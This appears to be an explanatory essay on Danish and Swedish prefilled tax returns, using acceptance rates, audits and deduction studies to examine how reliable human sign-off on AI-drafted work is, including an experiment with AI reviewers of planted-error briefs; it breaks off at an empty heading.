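# Prefilled tax returns in Denmark and Sweden as a precedent for human sign-off on AI-generated work

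## What do Danish and Swedish taxpayers receive, and what must they do with it?

A prefilled tax return is one that the tax agency completes from data it already holds and sends to the taxpayer to check. Denmark and Sweden prepare one for nearly every taxpayer. Employers, banks and other bodies tell the agency what they paid or charged each person during the year. The agency uses these figures to calculate the tax, and the taxpayer corrects the result or lets it stand. In Denmark, 5.6 million people paid tax for the 2025 income year, according to *Knap 4 mio. borgere får penge tilbage i skat* (2026), a statistical release from the Danish Tax Agency (Skattestyrelsen).

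In many workplaces, an AI system now similarly drafts a message to a client, a contract or a piece of software, and a professional reads and approves it. The person who once did the work now reviews it, and approving a draft takes much less effort than checking it. Danes have been in that position with their taxes since 1988, and most, like most Swedes, change nothing on the form. If professionals treat AI drafts the same way, their approval may be worth less than it looks. But the analogy could fail, because a tax return is a narrow document that the tax agency assembles from other people's records. Whether it holds depends largely on exactly what taxpayers receive and what they have to do with it.

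### From self-declaration to silent acceptance

The OECD's *Third Party Reporting Arrangements and Pre-filled Tax Returns* (2008), which draws on interviews with officials of both tax agencies, gives the history of these returns. Denmark had required everyone to file a return since 1946. It introduced a simpler form for ordinary taxpayers in 1982 and issued its first prefilled return in 1988. A law from the same year allowed people who found the figures correct and adequate to send nothing back. Under this rule, called silent acceptance, a taxpayer who does nothing has legally accepted the figures.

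Sweden made filing compulsory in 1903, introduced a simplified return in 1987, and began sending prefilled returns to some taxpayers in 1995. A second version of the prefilled return followed in 2003. The OECD recorded a Swedish proposal to copy the Danish rule, but the proposal still faced legal obstacles at the time. In 2026, Swedes still have to approve their returns.

Tax agencies elsewhere had long collected the same reports from employers and banks. They usually withheld them until people had filed, then compared the returns with the reports and followed up on discrepancies. The whole cycle for one tax year could take up to three years. Denmark and Sweden instead showed taxpayers the reported figures first, to save them work. The Danish agency considered even electronic filing second best. It wanted most citizens not to have to worry about a tax return at all, and by that standard a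 taxpayer who glances at the figures and does nothing is a success.

### Where the figures come from

The Danish and Swedish tax agencies prefill returns using third-party reports, which contain data on a person's income, interest or deductions sent by an employer, bank, union or other body. According to the OECD, in 2006 the Danish agency received 67 million reports for 4.6 million taxpayers, or about 15 per taxpayer, and the Swedish agency received 80 million for 7.2 million, or about 11 per taxpayer. More than 99% arrived electronically.

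Each report includes the person's national identity number. Both countries require anyone who takes a job or opens a bank account to provide that number, so the tax agency can put an employer's wage figures and a bank's interest figures on the same person's return without having to guess from names and addresses.

The agencies also check the reports before any taxpayer sees them. At the time of the OECD's interviews, Danish programs tested every field, and staff then saw the totals beside those of earlier years, along with oddities such as a very large payment into a pension scheme that allowed only a limited deduction. The Swedish agency held batches with too many suspected errors in a "waiting room", for instance when a company had resent last year's file. About 5–7% of Swedish reports contained an error that needed attention, though in many cases one large company had repeated the same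 mistake. The figure covers incoming reports before correction, so it does not measure how many finished returns were wrong.

Third parties now supply most of the information on a Danish tax return. Skatteministeriet's *SAU Alm.del* (2024), a written answer from the tax minister to the Danish parliament's tax committee, gives the tax agency's estimate that third-party reports account for about 90% of the total amount across all assessments. Skatteministeriet's older fact sheet, *Årsopgørelsen klares automatisk*, gives a share of almost 96% for 2013, based on the number of entries rather than the amount in kroner.

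When the OECD wrote, the reports covered every major kind of income except self-employment and rent. The agencies flagged sales of houses and shares on the return, but the seller had to work out the gain.

### What a Danish employee does

A nurse in Odense, for example, has one employer, a mortgage and a union membership, and drives 20 km to work. In January 2026 her employer, her bank and others send their figures for 2025 to the Danish tax agency, Skattestyrelsen. In February the agency combines the figures and calculates her tax. Her tax assessment notice (*årsopgørelse*) appears in the agency's online service, TastSelv, on 23 March, according to the calendar in Skattestyrelsen's *Your tax assessment notice is ready*. People exempt from digital post get a printed copy by 24 April.

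A Danish taxpayer receives a finished calculation of her refund or the tax she owes. Usually it is a refund. In mid-April 2026, the tax agency, Skattestyrelsen, counted 4.0 million people due a refund, about 6,700 kroner each on average, and almost 800,000 who owed tax. The agency starts paying refunds automatically on 24 April. The deadline for changes is 20 May, which the agency extended this year from the usual 1 May, so a taxpayer may well receive her refund before her time to check the calculation runs out.

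In *Tax assessment notice (årsopgørelse)*, Skattestyrelsen asks taxpayers to open the notice, update anything incorrect or missing, go through their deductions and see whether they have paid too much or too little. But they cannot change their wages in box 11, which the agency has locked. Øresunddirekt's *Guide to the Danish tax assessment notice* (2026), for people who live in Sweden and work in Denmark, explains that anyone with a wrong wage figure must first contact the employer. Taxpayers have to contact their union about a wrong union fee and their insurance fund about a wrong unemployment insurance contribution.

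By the ministry's figures, locked boxes covered almost 90% of the tax base in 2012, up from practically nothing in 2008. The nurse can still object to a locked figure. If the agency has not dealt with her objection by the deadline, the objection becomes a request to reopen her assessment under section 15 of the consolidated Tax Control Act (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse af skattekontrolloven*, 2024).

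So her review consists mostly of adding things that nobody has reported, such as her commute. Denmark gives a deduction for commuting when home and workplace are more than 12 km apart, but only for days on which the person travels. For 2006 the agency began to calculate the deduction itself, from home addresses and employers' reports, because the deduction had been the main reason people adjusted their returns. Officials conceded to the OECD that the method was unlikely to suit anyone who moved house or changed jobs during the year. The agency later gave the task back to taxpayers. Skattestyrelsen's *Årsopgørelsens vigtigste fradrag og indtægter* (2021) told commuters to enter the deduction themselves that year, and in 2026 the nurse has to do the same. The agency can work out the distance from her address and employer, but not the number of days she worked from home.

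If everything is right, the taxpayer does nothing and the figures stand. The figures are a default, meaning a value or outcome that stands unless the person changes it. Another default is the renewal of a magazine subscription unless the reader cancels.

Under Denmark's old Tax Control Act, taxpayers could skip filing if the figures on their tax notice were correct and complete. Section 2 of the current act, which applies from the 2018 income year, goes further and removes the duty to report anything that an independent third party has reported, or should have reported, for use in the notice. The legal commentary *Skattekontrolloven med kommentarer* explains that lawmakers also dropped the old word for a tax return, *selvangivelse* ("self-declaration"), because by then the great majority of taxpayers received a notice directly. The only prefilled figures taxpayers must still correct are their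 own advance estimates of income or deductions, if these turned out wrong.

Not every Dane can file by doing nothing. Self-employed people and those with foreign income or property often get a form they must fill in by 1 July. If they don't, the tax agency estimates their tax and, according to Skattestyrelsen's *General information about your tax estimate letter*, gives them 15 days to file their own return.

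### What a Swedish employee does

The first steps are almost the same for the same nurse in Uppsala. Her employer, her bank and the Swedish Social Insurance Agency report her income, and Skatteverket, the Swedish Tax Agency, enters it on her return. If she has a digital mailbox, the return arrives between 2 and 6 March 2026, according to Skatteverket's *Datum för deklarationen 2026*. A posted return can arrive as late as 15 April. She can file from 17 March and must do so by 4 May.

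In Sweden, the taxpayer must act even if every figure is right, because the return counts as filed only when she approves it. According to Skatteverket's *Declaring taxes*, she can do this through the agency's e-service, by text message, by phone or by signing a paper form. The agency then reviews the return and sends her a final tax statement. If she was required to file and hasn't, it sends her an order to do so.

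Correcting the return takes more trouble than approving it. A taxpayer can use the codes that come with it only if she changes nothing. To change or add a figure online, she needs an electronic ID. Changes also delay the refund. A taxpayer who digitally approves an unchanged return by 31 March can receive her refund between 7 and 10 April. One who adds a deduction waits until June at the earliest, and even an attachment counts as a change. Skatteverket presumably pays refunds on unchanged returns first because they need less checking, but paying them two months earlier also rewards taxpayers for finding nothing wrong.

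The Swedish agency and taxpayer divide the work much as in Denmark. In a line-by-line description of the 2024 return, Skatteverket lists wages, sick pay, pensions, interest, dividends and many gains on investment funds among the amounts it fills in from reports. The nurse enters her full commuting costs, and the agency subtracts the first 11,000 kronor. She also adds any profit from letting or selling her home. A business owner adds the business's profit or loss. The countries differ on union fees. The OECD wrote in 2008 that Swedish unions had to report them, but the 2024 Swedish return has no line for them.

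A Swedish taxpayer has more freedom than a Danish one to overwrite the figures the agency has entered. If her wages are wrong, Skatteverket's *Deklaration* directs her first to her employer, who should send in a corrected report. If the employer doesn't, she should change the figure herself. Skatteverket keeps some amounts fixed, including the tax reductions for home repairs and domestic help and the assessed value of a house. If one of those is wrong, she explains the problem in a comment field.

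However she signs, the nurse vouches for both the information she entered and the prefilled figures she left unchanged. Her approval is therefore a sign-off, which means that a named person approves a draft, the draft then takes effect, and that person may be held responsible for it. An engineer similarly signs off on a set of drawings when she puts her name to them before the builders start work.

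### Silence and approval

An employee whose return is correct thus does not have to do anything in Denmark but must approve it in Sweden. According to the OECD note, no response counts as acceptance in Denmark, and the agency's instruction in Skattestyrelsen's *Tax assessment notice in E-tax (TastSelv)* reads: "If everything looks okay, you do not have to do anything." Popular accounts sometimes miss this difference. Conversable Economist's blog post *When Government Pre-Fills Income Tax Returns* wrongly states that Danes who are happy with the calculation "send a confirmation note".

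The mistake may come from the online service, where Danes who make changes finish by pressing a button marked Accept. The blog post also dates the Danish notice to 2008, twenty years after the first prefilled return in the OECD's chronology.

Sweden also lets taxpayers stay silent in a limited case. When Skatteverket notifies a taxpayer that a reported figure has changed, she does not need to reply if the new figure is right, and the agency taxes her on it.

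Designers of AI tools can choose either arrangement. A program that holds a drafted email until its user clicks "send" works like the Swedish return, while one that sends the email after ten minutes unless the user objects works like the Danish notice. Unlike silence, approval under the Swedish arrangement leaves a record that somebody acted, but a texted code is no evidence that the taxpayer compared the wage figure with her payslips.

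Rubber-stamping means approving something without checking it. A manager who signs forty expense claims in two minutes is rubber-stamping them, and would sign just as readily if half were wrong.

Automation bias, which means relying too much on an automated output, is harder to spot because a person can read every line and still fall into it. It can involve following wrong advice, as when a driver turns into a closed road because she is following her navigation system. It can also involve missing what the output fails to flag. The nurse in Odense does this if she reads her whole notice and finds every figure correct, but doesn't notice that the box for her commute is empty.

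## What does it show that most people accept the form unchanged?

The acceptance rate is the share of drafts or forms that people approve unchanged. For prefilled returns in 2006, the OECD reports a rate of 72% in Denmark and an estimated 60–65% in Sweden. A Conversable Economist post gives a rate of about 80% for Denmark, drawing on an OECD report with data from around 2011.

Newer official figures give the rate only indirectly. In the 2020–21 session, the Danish tax minister told Folketinget, the parliament, that 1.6 million people change their notices. Denmark had about 5.2 million taxpayers in 2018, according to Skattestyrelsen's *Danskernes skattebetaling*. If the two counts cover roughly the same people, about 69% changed nothing, which is close to the 2006 rate. The counts come from different years, though, so the estimate could be off by several percentage points.

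In Sweden, 8.4 million people had to file in 2026. About 6.2 million of them, nearly three in four, could approve the return unchanged if they had no deductions or extra income to add, according to Skatteverket's *Färre deklarerade första dygnet*. Those returns looked complete to the agency, but some of the filers will have had something to add, such as commuting costs.

The number of early tax statements comes closer to a count of Swedes who accepted the form unchanged. Each April Skatteverket, the tax agency, sends a final statement mainly to people who have already approved an unchanged return digitally. It sent 4.4 million in April 2025, equal to 53% of all prefilled returns, up from 43% two years earlier. The 53% includes some young people who did not have to file, but it leaves out everyone who approved an unchanged return on paper or later in the spring, so the full acceptance rate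 is probably higher.

### Accepted and correct

The OECD used its 72% to describe both what taxpayers did and how good the returns were. In a table, it is the share of Danish returns "without adjustments". In the text, it is the share of taxpayers who received a return that could be accepted as "complete". These shares are the same only if every taxpayer with an incomplete return noticed and corrected it. If 72 out of 100 Danes changed nothing but ten of them had forgotten to add their commute, only 62 received a complete return.

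Danish statistics rest on a milder version of the same assumption. According to Skattestyrelsen's *Langt størstedelen af borgerne efterlever skattereglerne* (2025), 86% of citizens gave correct tax information for 2022. This figure comes from audits of a random sample, so it is far better evidence than an acceptance rate. But the auditors did not test whether the third-party reports were right. Someone whose notice consists entirely of locked boxes counts as having followed the rules without doing anything, even if her employer reported the wrong wage and she never noticed.

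The speed of approval doesn't show whether people checked their returns either. In 2026, 1.34 million Swedes, about one in six, approved their returns within a day of the filing service opening, but anyone with an electronic ID had been able to read the return for eleven days by then.

### What an 80% acceptance rate leaves open

If nobody changes a correct form, the acceptance rate depends on two numbers. The error rate, q, is the share of forms that are wrong before anyone reviews them. A form that lacks a deduction the taxpayer is owed counts as wrong here, even if every figure on it is right. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong forms whose error the reviewer finds and corrects. Reviewers then change a share q × d of all forms, and the acceptance rate is

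1 − qd.

Suppose 20 forms in 100 are wrong and taxpayers correct all 20. The acceptance rate is 80%, and every accepted form is right. Now suppose that 40 are wrong and taxpayers correct half of them. They again change 20 forms and accept 80, but 20 of those 80 contain an escaped error, meaning one that is still there after the reviewer has approved the form. A quarter of the accepted forms are wrong. In general, the share of accepted forms that are wrong is q(1 − d) ÷ (1 − qd), and it can take almost any value at the same acceptance rate:

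| Error rate (q) | Detection rate (d) | Acceptance rate | Accepted forms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 25% | 80% | 80% | 6% |
| 40% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 25% | 80% | 75% |

A detection rate of 50% could mean that everybody reads the form with moderate care, or equally that half check it perfectly and the other half accept it without checking. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases.

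An acceptance rate of 80% means that at least 20% of the forms were wrong or incomplete, since taxpayers can't correct errors that aren't there. It also means that some people checked the form, because the rate would be 100% if everyone had approved it without checking.

Even this minimum no longer holds if people make false corrections, such as claiming a deduction they aren't entitled to. If 10 of 100 forms are wrong, and taxpayers correct five of them while 15 other people add errors to correct forms, the acceptance rate is again 80%.

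Changes in the acceptance rate are no easier to interpret. If acceptance rises from 80% to 90%, the tax agency may have cut the share of forms with errors from 20% to 10%, with taxpayers still catching every error. Or 20% of forms may still contain errors, and taxpayers now catch only half of them. The same ambiguity arises when an employer's staff accept more AI drafts. To find out which happened, the agency or employer has to know what errors the accepted work contained, either by auditing a sample or by planting errors in advance.

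### When checking is worth the trouble

Taxpayers who accept the form without checking it may still be acting sensibly. Let c be the cost of checking a form and L the cost of an escaped error, both in minutes or both in money. A share q of forms contain an error, a check finds a share d of those, and each one it finds saves L. On average, then, a check saves q × d × L. It is worth doing when

q × d × L > c,

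or, put differently, when the error rate is above c ÷ (d × L).

Suppose the nurse in Odense would need half an hour to check her notice, and she values that time at 100 kroner. An error would cost her 1,000 kroner on average, and she would find about half of any errors. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 20% of notices like hers are wrong. If she has one employer, rents a flat near the hospital and has nothing to deduct, her own risk is probably far lower, and she can leave the notice alone. If she drives 20 km to work, she already knows the notice is incomplete, because nobody has reported her commute. How much checking is sensible varies a lot between people who receive the same kind of form.

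It also depends on who pays for the error. The nurse loses money if a deduction is missing, but if an item of income is missing, the state loses money, and she does only if the agency finds the error later. For errors in her favor, her own L may be close to zero or even negative, so under the formula she has no reason to look for them.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-drafted work. In its example, a reviewer checks a short business brief containing nine figures. Each figure takes three minutes to look up, so checking all nine takes 27 minutes, and doing so finds any error. An error that reaches the client takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to fix. If more than 4.5% of briefs (27 ÷ 600) contain an error, checking every figure takes less time overall than checking none. If fewer do, the reviewer saves time by sending the brief out unread.

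Lijo, an independent researcher, also models a reviewer who can choose how long to look. Each extra minute is less likely than the last to reveal an error. Suppose she needs five minutes on average to find an error when there is one. Fixing it takes ten minutes, and letting it through loses 600, as before. She should then skip the check if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)). Above that level, she should search just long enough that 0.85% of her drafts go out with an error.

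Oddly, better drafts do not lead to better finished work, at least until they become good enough not to check. This reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are wrong, and about four minutes if 2% are wrong. Her acceptance rate rises from 91% to 99% as the drafts improve, but in both cases 0.85% reach her clients with errors.

This depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly searching finds errors, and he finds that the share of escaped errors changes under other assumptions. He has not tested the prediction on people. But it suggests that even when reviewers do everything right, a rising acceptance rate needn't mean that clients see fewer mistakes.

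### When the reviewer believes the wrong error rate

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows how often the drafts are wrong. In Lijo's model, she loses more by overestimating their reliability than by underestimating it. Suppose the same reviewer gets drafts of which well over 8.5% are wrong. If she believes they are ten times as reliable as they are, she spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, but she loses a net 33.5 minutes once the model counts the additional errors she misses. If she believes they are ten times worse than they are, she loses only about seven minutes.

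Lijo then ran an experiment with the nine-figure brief. The reviewers were separate sessions of an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewers were told to count each lookup as a loss of three minutes and each error they missed as a loss of ten hours.

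In 120 reviews, Lijo gave the model the true error rate. When it was 2%, the model checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, where a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an expected 30, the model checked every line in 54% of reviews. From 10% upward it always checked everything. It had evidently done the calculation in its instructions, and in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none.

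Sometimes looking up just one would have been better. In a separate test with 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, one lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. With these rates in the formula, a single lookup is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 1.6%, because it takes only three minutes. Continuing from one lookup to all nine is worthwhile only above about 5.9%. At an error rate of 5%, one well-chosen lookup saves around four minutes per draft compared with a full check. The 4.5% threshold therefore applies to the choice between checking everything and checking nothing, and a single lookup can be worthwhile well below it.

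Lijo also misled the model about the drafts, giving it 40 briefs, 30% of which were wrong, and telling it that the drafter's error rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews. When he told it the true rate for the same drafts, it looked something up in every review. With the false figure, 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error, compared with none with the true one. Over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of damage.

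When the model was misled, it looked up lines less often, but it still corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed. Looking less often was right by its own standard, because 3% is below the 4.5% threshold.

A warning made little difference. In a third version, Lijo told the model to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labelled the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing. Errors got past review in 17.5% of briefs.

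Twelve of the 40 briefs were wrong. The model corrected all 12 when it knew the true error rate, and three when it was misled about it. If it left the correct briefs alone, it accepted 70% of the briefs in the first case and 92.5% in the second. A manager who saw only those acceptance rates would think the drafts were better in the second case. If she took the corrections as a measure of quality, she would estimate an error rate of 7.5%, a quarter of the real one, and might pass that estimate on to the next reviewer. Too much trust can sustain itself this way, because reviewers who stop checking also stop finding the errors that would give them reason to check.

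Skipping the check is safer when somebody has measured how reliable the drafts are. Lijo calculates that someone has to check about 67 drafts in full and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%. His AI drafter, the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5, produced 140 briefs with no errors of its own, which puts its error rate below 2.1%, low enough that nobody needed to review those briefs at the prices in the experiment.

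A taxpayer can hardly estimate the error rate from her own notices. If she has checked one a year for ten years and found no errors, she can rule out only an error rate above about 26%. She would need 67 years to rule out a rate above 4.5%. She therefore has to rely on the agency's reputation and on what she knows about her own circumstances, such as a new job or a house sale. Her trust may be well founded, since third-party reports supply most of the amounts on a Danish notice, but she can't infer from this that the boxes no third party fills in are correct.

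### Sweden's reward for changing nothing

Swedish taxpayers also have a reason to accept the form that is unrelated to its accuracy. Those who approve it digitally and unchanged by 31 March get their refund about two months before everyone else.

Skatteverket's *Få skatteåterbäring* defines a change broadly. Reporting the sale of a home or rental income from it counts, and so does a written comment about the return. So a taxpayer who uses the comment field to point out an error in a fixed amount loses the early refund. A taxpayer can also lose it without doing anything, if her employer or bank sends a corrected figure after the agency has prepared her return.

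The rule gives millions of Swedes a reason to leave their returns alone. Of the 6.2 million who could approve their returns unchanged in 2026, 4.9 million were due a refund.

The formula for checking needs one more term to cover this. Let k be what it costs the taxpayer to correct an error after she has found it, including the two-month wait. A correction then gains her L − k, so checking pays only when

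q × d × (L − k) > c.

For most people k should be small. Suppose the nurse in Uppsala is due a refund of 6,000 kronor and has forgotten a deduction that would cut her tax by 900. At 4% interest, waiting two months for the refund costs her about 40 kronor, so she should claim the deduction. If she needs the refund to pay her rent in April, waiting is much worse for her. And if the deduction is worth only 30 kronor, she is better off approving a return she knows is incomplete. The rule also gives her less time to look for mistakes, because anyone who wants the early refund has to finish nearly five weeks before the ordinary deadline.

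Danes who change their notice face much less delay. More than 95% of those who do so online get a new notice immediately, according to the tax minister's answer to parliament. The refund totals that Skattestyrelsen published in April 2026 already included changes made up to 17 April, a week before the first payments. The agency can hold a refund for a manual check, but a Dane who adds a commuting deduction in March will normally be paid at the same time as everyone else.

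It is clear enough that the early refund raises the acceptance rate in Sweden, but the size of the effect is unknown. Suppose that 40% of returns lack something and that taxpayers ordinarily correct 60% of those. If wanting an early refund lowers that to 50%, the acceptance rate rises from 76% to 80%, and the share of all returns that go through with an error rises from 16% to 20%.

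## Do real taxpayers correct what a prefilled form gets wrong or leaves out?

Auditing a sample of returns can show how many errors taxpayers miss. A reform can also reveal missed errors. If a tax agency starts to prefill a deduction that people used to add themselves, and the number of claims jumps, many people had probably been leaving it out. Economists have used both methods in Denmark. In Finland they could also compare people who got a prefilled return with similar people who had to fill in a blank one.

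### What random audits can show

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The unannounced audits took place in 2007 and covered returns for 2006.

Random selection matters because tax agencies usually audit returns that look suspicious. If an agency picks 1,000 people with unusually large deductions and finds errors in 600 of their returns, it can't conclude that 60% of all returns are wrong. It needs a random sample to estimate the error rate among all taxpayers. Denmark still runs random audits. According to the European Commission's *Mind the Gap Report* (2025), the Danish agency draws larger samples from high-risk groups than from low-risk ones, so it has to weight the results to describe the whole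 population.

*Essays in Empirical Public Finance* (Skov 2013), a doctoral thesis that uses the 2007 audits, reports an evasion rate of 42% for self-reported net income and 0.3% for income that third parties reported.

The 0.3% rate doesn't show how carefully Danes check the prefilled part of the return, because auditors see a return only after the taxpayer has had the chance to correct it. Perhaps 0.3% of reported income was missing from the start and nobody noticed, or perhaps 3% was missing and taxpayers corrected nine-tenths of it. Accurate prefilling is the likelier explanation, given how many checks the agency runs on incoming reports, but the audit results are consistent with both.

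Some of the audits were also poorly suited to finding mistakes in the third-party reports. If a taxpayer had no self-reported income or deductions, the audit could consist of a computer comparing her return with those reports, and she would hear about it only if they differed. This check would miss an employer's wrong wage figure, because the same figure would appear in both the return and the employer's report.

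The low rate does show that few people replaced a reported figure with a lower one when the agency let them edit nearly every box. They had good reason not to, since the agency already had the employer's figure.

The more recent audits behind the Danish agency's 86% compliance figure for 2022 did not test the third-party reports either. The European Commission says that Denmark's personal income tax gap, the tax that people owe but don't pay, is concentrated in self-reported income. Denmark estimates this gap from random audits but does not publish recent figures.

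Much of that missing income was never on the form. About one Dane in five did undeclared work in 2017 and 2021, which cost the state 13.7 billion kroner a year. People who hide cash income know it is missing from their return, so the tax gap is a poor guide to how well taxpayers review a return. The gap also leaves out errors in the state's favor, such as when someone forgets a deduction and pays too much tax.

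### The deductions that auditors did not look for

Forgotten deductions were common, but the 2007 audits would usually have missed them. Tax officials told Skov and his co-author, Christian Gillitzer, that the auditors did not investigate boxes in which the taxpayer had claimed nothing, such as when someone gave 2,000 kroner to the Red Cross and forgot to enter it. Among the 872 audited taxpayers who had claimed a deduction for gifts to charity, the auditors found that 7% had claimed too much and 3% too little. These rates suggest that donors who claimed the deduction handled it well, but they leave out donors who forgot to claim it.

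A 2008 reform exposed these omissions. Through the 2007 tax year, donors had to add their gifts to the notice themselves. From 2008, charities reported gifts to the agency, which entered them on the notice. The number of people with a deduction doubled in one year, from 150,311 to 300,122, while the total value of the deductions rose by only 15%. The average deduction fell from 4,671 kroner to 2,697 because most of the new ones were small.

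The charities' own records show no jump in donations in 2008, and the number of approved charities hardly changed, rising from 790 to 796. Most of the extra deductions must therefore have been for the kinds of gifts people were already making.

Skov and Gillitzer first estimated the average missing deduction at 786 kroner. In *The Use of Third-Party Information Reporting for Tax Deductions*, Gillitzer and Skov (2018) adjusted for the existing trend in claims and got 370 kroner, with a rise in total value of about 7%. A deduction for a gift cuts the donor's tax by about a third of the amount, so the typical donor lost roughly 120 to 260 kroner a year.

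These figures come closer to a detection rate than any audit does, because before the reform the notice omitted the deduction for every donor entitled to one. If about as many people were entitled to it in 2007 as in 2008, roughly half of them corrected the omission.

Before prefilling, people were much more likely to claim large deductions than small ones. Claims below 500 kroner rose almost tenfold when the agency began to prefill them, so only a little over one in ten of the people entitled to such a deduction had been claiming it. For all claims below 2,500 kroner, the share was about a third (77,046 out of 226,855). The number of claims above 3,000 kroner barely changed, which suggests that nearly everyone with a large deduction had already been entering it. Overall, donors had been claiming around 90% of the total amount they were entitled to deduct.

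Some of the omissions were sensible, because few people would look for a receipt to save so little tax. Under the rules at the time, a gift counted only if the donor gave at least 500 kroner to the same charity, and the first 500 kroner of a donor's gifts were not deductible. A person who gave 600 kroner could deduct 100, which saved about 33 kroner in tax.

But many of them lost the money year after year. About 153,000 people had a deduction in 2008 but none in 2006 or 2007, and 68% of them also had one in each of the next three years. This 68% were evidently regular donors, and many had probably been giving regularly before 2008 too.

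The reform corrected taxpayers' returns but did not make taxpayers better at reviewing them. The Danish tax agency locked the new donation figure for most taxpayers, so those who find a mistake in it have to ask the charity to send a new report. Sweden's tax agency, Skatteverket, also fills in the gift amount that qualifies for a tax reduction and does not let taxpayers change it.

### A prefilled form against a blank one

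The Danish reform can't show whether prefilling the rest of the notice made donors more likely to forget their gifts, because they might have forgotten them on a blank form too. Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016), in *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance*, could test this because Finland introduced prefilled returns gradually. About 7% of taxpayers received one for 1995 and 57% for 1997, while everyone else still had to complete a full return.

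Whether people received a prefilled return depended partly on where they lived. In some municipalities the agency included only pensioners and young people with low earnings, while in others it included all regular taxpayers. Kotakorpi and Laamanen matched each person who received a prefilled return for the first time with someone who met the same criteria but lived in a municipality with different rules. They compared how the two groups' returns changed from the year before.

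The Finnish procedure was close to Denmark's silent acceptance. The prefilled return came in late May, the taxpayer had until mid-June to correct it, and if she did nothing the agency's figures stood. People with a prefilled return reported more of what the agency had filled in and less of what it had left for them to add:

| Item | Share reporting it the year before | Change with a prefilled return |
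|---|---|---|
| Mortgage interest, prefilled from 1997 | 21.5% | up 5.1 percentage points |
| Deductions the taxpayer had to add | about 44% | down 12.6 points |
| Income the taxpayer had to add | 9.4% | down 1.3 points |

About 29 of every 100 people who would otherwise have claimed a deduction, such as commuting costs or student loan interest, no longer did. Reported wages did not change, as one would expect, since everyone knew that employers reported them.

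The Finnish study is better evidence about prefilling than the Danish reform. Danish charities started reporting gifts in the same year that the tax agency started prefilling them, whereas the Finnish agency had the same third-party reports on both groups and showed them to only one. Kotakorpi and Laamanen also repeated the analysis as if people had received their prefilled returns a year earlier than they did, and found no effect on any item, so the two groups do not seem to have been on different trends beforehand.

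The space for commuting costs was empty in both groups. But Finns with a blank return had to work through the whole form, while those with a prefilled return could leave it as it was. Having part of the form completed for them made people less likely to complete the rest. If the same holds for AI drafts, a lawyer who reviews a drafted contract may fail to add a clause that she would have included if she had written the contract herself.

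The study can't show how many of the lost deductions were genuine. Kotakorpi and Laamanen knew which deductions the agency had approved, but the agency rarely audited individual returns. Some of the claims that disappeared may therefore have been false, and losing those would have made the final return more accurate.

They find no effect on total taxable income or tax paid, and conclude that prefilled returns appear to be a good idea. But their estimates are too imprecise to show that taxpayers lost nothing. Deductions that people had to add fell by an average of 469 markkas per person, which would cost them about 140 markkas each at a tax rate of 30%. The estimated rise in tax is 43 markkas, with a margin of error of about 330, so the data are consistent with both a loss of 140 markkas and no loss.

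### Forgetting, effort or evasion

Evasion explains little of this. Finns with prefilled returns reported less income but also claimed less in deductions, whereas someone trying to cheat would claim more. In Denmark, donors who left out a gift only increased their own tax.

Fear of being caught does not seem to explain why people claimed fewer deductions. Kotakorpi and Laamanen consider whether a prefilled form made people think the agency knew more about them than they had realized, so that some stopped claiming false deductions. But those people should then have reported more income too, and they reported less. The deductions they dropped were also mainly small, which would be odd if they feared an audit, since an auditor is more likely to look at large ones.

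Kotakorpi and Laamanen think effort is the best explanation. Anyone with a blank return has to read the instructions and look for receipts anyway, so adding one more deduction takes little extra time. Someone with a prefilled return can skip that work unless they want to add a deduction, and a small one may not be worth it. If effort is the reason, people with prefilled returns would drop small claims and keep large ones, and they did. In the Finnish study, the number of claims above about 7,000 markkas did not fall significantly.

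Sweden has recently increased the difference in effort between approving a return and correcting it. In 2026, Skatteverket recommends a new, simpler online service to people who only want to approve their return. People can't use it to change or add a figure.

The Danish data also suggest that effort keeps some people from adding missing deductions. Gillitzer and Skov looked at people who had a charitable deduction every year once the agency prefilled it, and checked which of them had claimed one in 2007, before prefilling began. People who entered other work expenses themselves that year were about 8 percentage points more likely to have claimed the charitable deduction, while those with a prefilled deduction for unemployment insurance were only 2 points more likely. Once someone has opened the form to add one deduction, adding another takes little extra effort.

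The strongest link, 18.5 points, was with the commuting deduction, which the agency was calculating itself at the time. Many commuters may have had to open the form to correct that calculation and entered their gifts while they were there. Or commuters may differ from other people in ways the comparison doesn't capture.

Forgetting a deduction, or not knowing about it, is harder to rule out than Kotakorpi and Laamanen suggest. People surely remember a large expense better than a small one, so accidental omissions could be concentrated among small amounts, contrary to what they argue. Someone who never opens the instructions may also not learn that a deduction exists. The Danish donors who missed their deduction every year could have done so unknowingly or by choice, since some may not have known that gifts were deductible and others may have decided each spring that claiming the deduction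 wasn't worth the trouble.

Another chapter of Skov's thesis makes it less likely that the sums were too small for people to care about. From the 2009 tax year, Denmark charged interest on unpaid tax from 1 January. Before that, people could wait until 1 July without charge. Interest on the median bill of 2,800 kroner was less than half a krone a day, yet people paid about 50 days earlier on average, saving at most 25 kroner on a bill of that size. But they did not pay before the notice arrived in March, and Skov's explanation is that they would have had to calculate the bill themselves.

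Donors had been giving up several times as much. The comparison is rough, because people may react more strongly to a penalty than to a missed saving, and the people who owed tax may not have been the ones who forgot their gifts. But it suggests that taxpayers act on small amounts when the notice states them and they only have to pay, but lose larger amounts when they have to remember the item and look up the figure.

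### When the figure is there but wrong

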